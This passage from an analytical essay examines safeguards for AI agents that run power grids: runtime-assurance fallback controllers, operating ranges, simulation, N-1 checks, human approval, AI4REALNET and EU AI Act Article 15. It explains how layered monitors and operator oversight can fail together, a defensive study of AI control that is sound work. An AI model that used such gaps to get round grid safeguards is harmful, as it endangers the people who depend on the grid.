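The software has to enforce the list in step 2. Dai and colleagues point out that a prompt is not an enforceable constraint. Telling a language model to leave a substation alone is therefore a weaker safeguard than giving it no command that reaches the substation.

### A guarantee that leaves out the agent

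Control engineers call this kind of arrangement runtime assurance, and under ideal conditions it gives a real guarantee. Let L be the list of disturbances that the designers consider, including no disturbance at all. Let R be the set of grid states from which the fallback controller can keep the grid within its limits, whatever sequence of disturbances from L occurs. If f(s, a, d) is the state that follows state s after action a and disturbance d, the rule is to allow an action only if

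f(s, a, d) ∈ R for every d in L,

and otherwise to let the fallback controller act. A grid that starts in R then stays in R. An allowed action leads to a state in R by the rule, and the fallback controller's action leads to one by the definition of R.

This argument doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so the guarantee holds even for a neural network that nobody understands or one that changes every night. But f has to predict the real grid correctly, the measurements have to show its true state, and L has to contain every disturbance that occurs. In an open-ended environment, a disturbance outside L will eventually occur, and it may push the grid outside R, where the guarantee no longer applies.

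Limiting the agent thus moves the problem to the list. This still helps, because engineers can inspect a list and a simple controller more easily than a neural network, and grid operators already keep such a list for the N-1 rule. Dai and colleagues also want designers to test decisions against the worst case within an "uncertainty set", a range of possible departures from expected conditions. That protects against disturbances of unexpected size, but someone still has to decide what the set contains.

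### What each limit assumes

The stated range works only if unfamiliar conditions show up in something the program measures. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, trace the idea to ISO 21448, the driving standard, under which developers define the conditions in which a system may operate, detect when it has left them and trigger a safe fallback. A range for a grid agent might require voltages between 390 and 415 kV. That would have been useful in Spain, where the transformer near Granada tripped at a voltage above this range. A relay wrongly set to trip at 80 percent of a line's limit is harder to detect, because every measurement looks normal until the line trips.

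A narrow range also means that people have to take over more often. If the grid is outside the range 5 percent of the time, they have to run it for 438 hours a year. Those will include many of the hardest hours, and the people will have had less practice because the agent handles the rest.

Simulating each action before choosing one is reliable only if the simulator includes whatever is about to go wrong. Suppose a line is at 98 percent of its limit and the agent can relieve it in two ways. Action A would leave the busiest line at 85 percent and action B would leave it at 92 percent, so A looks better in simulation. But if the busiest line after A has a faulty relay that the simulator omits, choosing A disconnects that line, while B would have been safe.

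The N-1 check limits the damage because it requires the grid to survive the loss of any one line, whatever the cause, including causes nobody thought of. It doesn't help if the technician made the same mistake on every relay in the substation, since the power that shifts from the first line may then trip the second. A wider margin would help in that case. If the simulator rejected any action that put a line above 75 percent, it would reject both A and B, even if nobody knew about the relays. But the margin would leave line capacity unused every day.

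Human approval works only if the operator has time to think and some independent view of the grid. In the Iberian blackout, Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe 22 seconds after the Granada trip. Nobody could have read a recommendation, checked it and approved it in that time. Advice can help keep a grid out of danger beforehand, but only automatic equipment is fast enough to act during a cascade.

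Even an operator with plenty of time may start approving suggestions out of habit. If the agent makes a suggestion at every step and one in 1,000 is bad, the operator will see a bad one about every three and a half days, among hundreds of good ones. The operator may also rely on the same faulty data as the agent.

The fallback controller has to cope with whatever state the agent leaves the grid in. On the 14-substation grid, doing nothing kept the power on for five and a half days on average, ample time for people to take over, but those runs began with a layout that no agent had changed. If an agent has rearranged several substations to relieve one line, doing nothing could become dangerous as soon as demand changes. A tester can check this by interrupting the agent at random moments and running the fallback controller from there.

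Several imperfect safeguards can look very strong together. Suppose the agent proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 steps, or about 105 times a year. If the simulator catches 99 percent of these and the operator catches 90 percent of the rest, one gets through about every ten years. That calculation assumes the safeguards fail independently. If two of the 105 harmful actions result from a fault that neither the simulator nor the operator's screen can show, both get through, and about twenty times as many harmful actions reach the grid as expected.

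### How grid companies use AI in late 2026

Most of the reported uses are in forecasting and planning, where mistakes are easier to correct. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to predict demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and results that nobody can audit hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or why it had acted. This is also a safety problem, because operators can't add a near miss to the list without reconstructing it.

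At the French grid operator RTE, Picault and Goubet connected language models to the company's simulation software (*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, 2026). One agent plans a study, a person approves the plan, other agents run the calculations, and the person checks the results. In preliminary tests, including some on grids of realistic size, an agent loaded a network, created the contingencies and completed an N-1 analysis. Picault and Goubet have not yet measured how often this works, and they list reliability over long studies and traceable results among the problems to solve before operational use.

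They also want the software to restrict each user's tools, so that people who operate the grid cannot change its structure with tools meant for planners. The software's filtering of results needs more caution. The full results are too long for a language model, so the software removes limit violations that it classifies as unimportant. The agent can request the details, but it must first infer that something may be missing.

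Most published plans for AI in real-time grid operation use it to advise operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes decision-support systems that would give operators recommendations at critical moments. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, concluded from its own trials that AI had enormous potential but that realising it would take time (PJM, 2024). *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is now funding more ambitious work on tools to manage grid operations, support operators in real time and speed up studies of new connections.

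The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the United States and much of Canada. They require grid operators to staff their real-time posts with NERC-certified people and to assess the state of the transmission grid at least every 30 minutes. An agent can support that work, but a certified person remains in charge. The standards don't specify how to test an agent's robustness, so they protect against a bad recommendation only if that person notices it. State regulators have begun to look at the software itself. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that New York's regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure in utilities' increasing use of AI.

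### AI4REALNET

The European Union is funding AI4REALNET, a project on how operators and agents could share control of electricity grids, railways and air traffic. It has a budget of about €4 million and runs from October 2023 to March 2027. Its partners include RTE and TenneT, which operates grids in the Netherlands and Germany. The project studies three arrangements: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full control by AI.

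The project's report for the year to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, describes an evaluation plan with 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios. Programs simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and the measures cover recovery as well as robustness. The plan also includes measures of operators' workload and trust in the system, neither of which the Grid2Op competitions scored.

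The plan has 62 measures but only 12 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent tests and an agent passed all of them, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22 percent. Adding measures doesn't reduce that uncertainty, and it makes chance findings more likely. At the usual 5 percent level, two equally good agents would differ significantly on about three of the 62 measures, so the researchers need to choose the most important ones before they see any results. They should also treat the recovery measures with caution, since one such measure proved erratic in the study of corrupted measurements co-written by Ricardo Bessa, the project's coordinator.

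The report's main comparative result is that an agent trained by imitation did better than agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. The imitation agent learned from ratings of several possible actions instead of a single correct one. Bessa's *AINETUS*, a later presentation of the project's software, describes an added program that tries to predict when an agent is about to fail. This could make the stated range of conditions more useful, because the operator would get a warning based on the agent's weaknesses as well as the state of the grid. However, if the program learns from simulated failures, it will recognise only conditions that resemble them. The project planned to combine its components on a computer at RTE in April 2026 and to release further software in September 2026 and March 2027.

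### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, to be robust. Under *Article 15* of the Act, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of robustness and perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults within the system or its environment. Developers may achieve this with backup or fail-safe plans, which would include a fallback controller. Systems that keep learning need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

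AAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the EU AI Act does not clearly define these terms. Article 15 doesn't specify which conditions count, or whether a developer should report average, worst-case or tail performance. Its phrase "as resilient as possible" resembles the idea of regret, which compares a system with the best achievable performance. But a system could meet an "appropriate" level of robustness with a good average, even if its performance collapses whenever a power line is down. The article requires developers to declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its robustness.

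The article leaves measurement methods to later work, which is running late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced emergency measures to finish the main European standards by the end of 2026. The catalogue of DIN, the German standards body, gives January 2027 as the date of the draft standard on accuracy and robustness (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), so the final version seems likely to miss the 2026 target. The standard covers all sectors, so it probably won't specify which failures a grid operator should test.

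The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also postponed the requirement itself. Article 15 now applies to AI in critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems already in service by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully installs one copy of an agent in November 2027 can keep installing identical copies afterwards. It is debatable whether an agent that retrains itself every night still has the same design.

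The requirement may not apply to many grid agents. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, a system is high-risk under this heading only if it is a safety component and its user is an officially designated "critical entity". The guidelines exclude systems that only support or optimise operations. The distinction is fine. In the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but one that warns the control centre of a coming outage so that an operator can switch loads is not, because it is only one of several safeguards and does not act by itself.

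An agent that recommends switching actions could fit either description. The 2026 regulation's definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, which is a good reason to cover such an agent. But if the Commission's reasoning about warnings prevails, leaving the final decision to a person could exempt the agent from the robustness requirement. That would be a mistake whenever the person has too little time or information to catch the agent's errors.

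### The risk of refusing

A company that rejects an agent because it might fail in an unlisted condition still relies on human operators, who might also fail in conditions nobody foresaw. In Spain, the operators' own response to the oscillations raised the voltage. Bessa argues that control rooms already overload their staff with separate screens, and that conventional tools can be too slow for decisions such as rearranging substations.

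This is a strong objection to demanding perfection only from agents. It doesn't show that adding an agent makes a grid safer, because agents can cause new failures while preventing old ones. Suppose a grid without an agent has a major blackout once every 20 years. An agent prevents half of these but causes a new kind of blackout once every 50 years. The total rate falls slightly, from 0.05 to 0.045 blackouts a year. If the new kind occurred once every 30 years instead, the total rate would rise to 0.058.

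Which of these is true could not be settled by experience on real grids, because distinguishing 0.05 blackouts a year from 0.045 would take about 15,000 years of records with the agent and another 15,000 without it. Companies therefore have to rely on near misses and simulated tests, so the design of those tests is very important.

### A fair comparison with human operators

A fair test would compare operators with their present tools, the agent alone, and operators with the agent. It should also include operators with a simple search program, since search accounted for much of agents' success in the Grid2Op competitions. All of them would face the same scenarios, with the same information and the same permitted actions. The simulator would have to model voltage and run in real time, without pausing for decisions. Operators would need to practice with the agent beforehand, including rejecting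 its advice.

An independent group should write the scenarios and keep them from both the agent's developers and the operators' trainers, as DARPA did for its novelty tests. Some scenarios should involve failures that appear in neither the agent's training nor the operators' manuals. Otherwise the test would compare only how well the agent and the operators had learned the failures they were prepared for.

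Operators and the agent need to be tested together because their separate results don't determine how well the combination performs. Suppose each fails in 10 percent of scenarios. If their failures are independent, the combination fails in 1 percent of scenarios when either can correct the other's mistakes, and in 19 percent when either can ruin the other's good decisions. If they always fail in the same scenarios, the combination fails in 10 percent.

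Such a test would be expensive but possible. Researchers would need about 430 independent scenarios for each arrangement to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10 to 5 percent. If a control-room crew can handle ten scenarios a day, each arrangement would take 43 crew-days, and several grid operators could share the work.

Researchers have made this kind of comparison in simpler settings. Dai and colleagues cite a laboratory study from late 2025 in which teams of AI agents ran a simulated supply chain, the Beer Game, at lower total cost than human teams. But the game has fixed rules, and total cost is a poor measure of how well a team handles rare disasters. AI4REALNET has many of the parts needed for a grid version, including simulators, failure generators and ways to measure workload. Its report covering the period to September 2025 compares agents with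 one another but gives no results for operators working with and without them.
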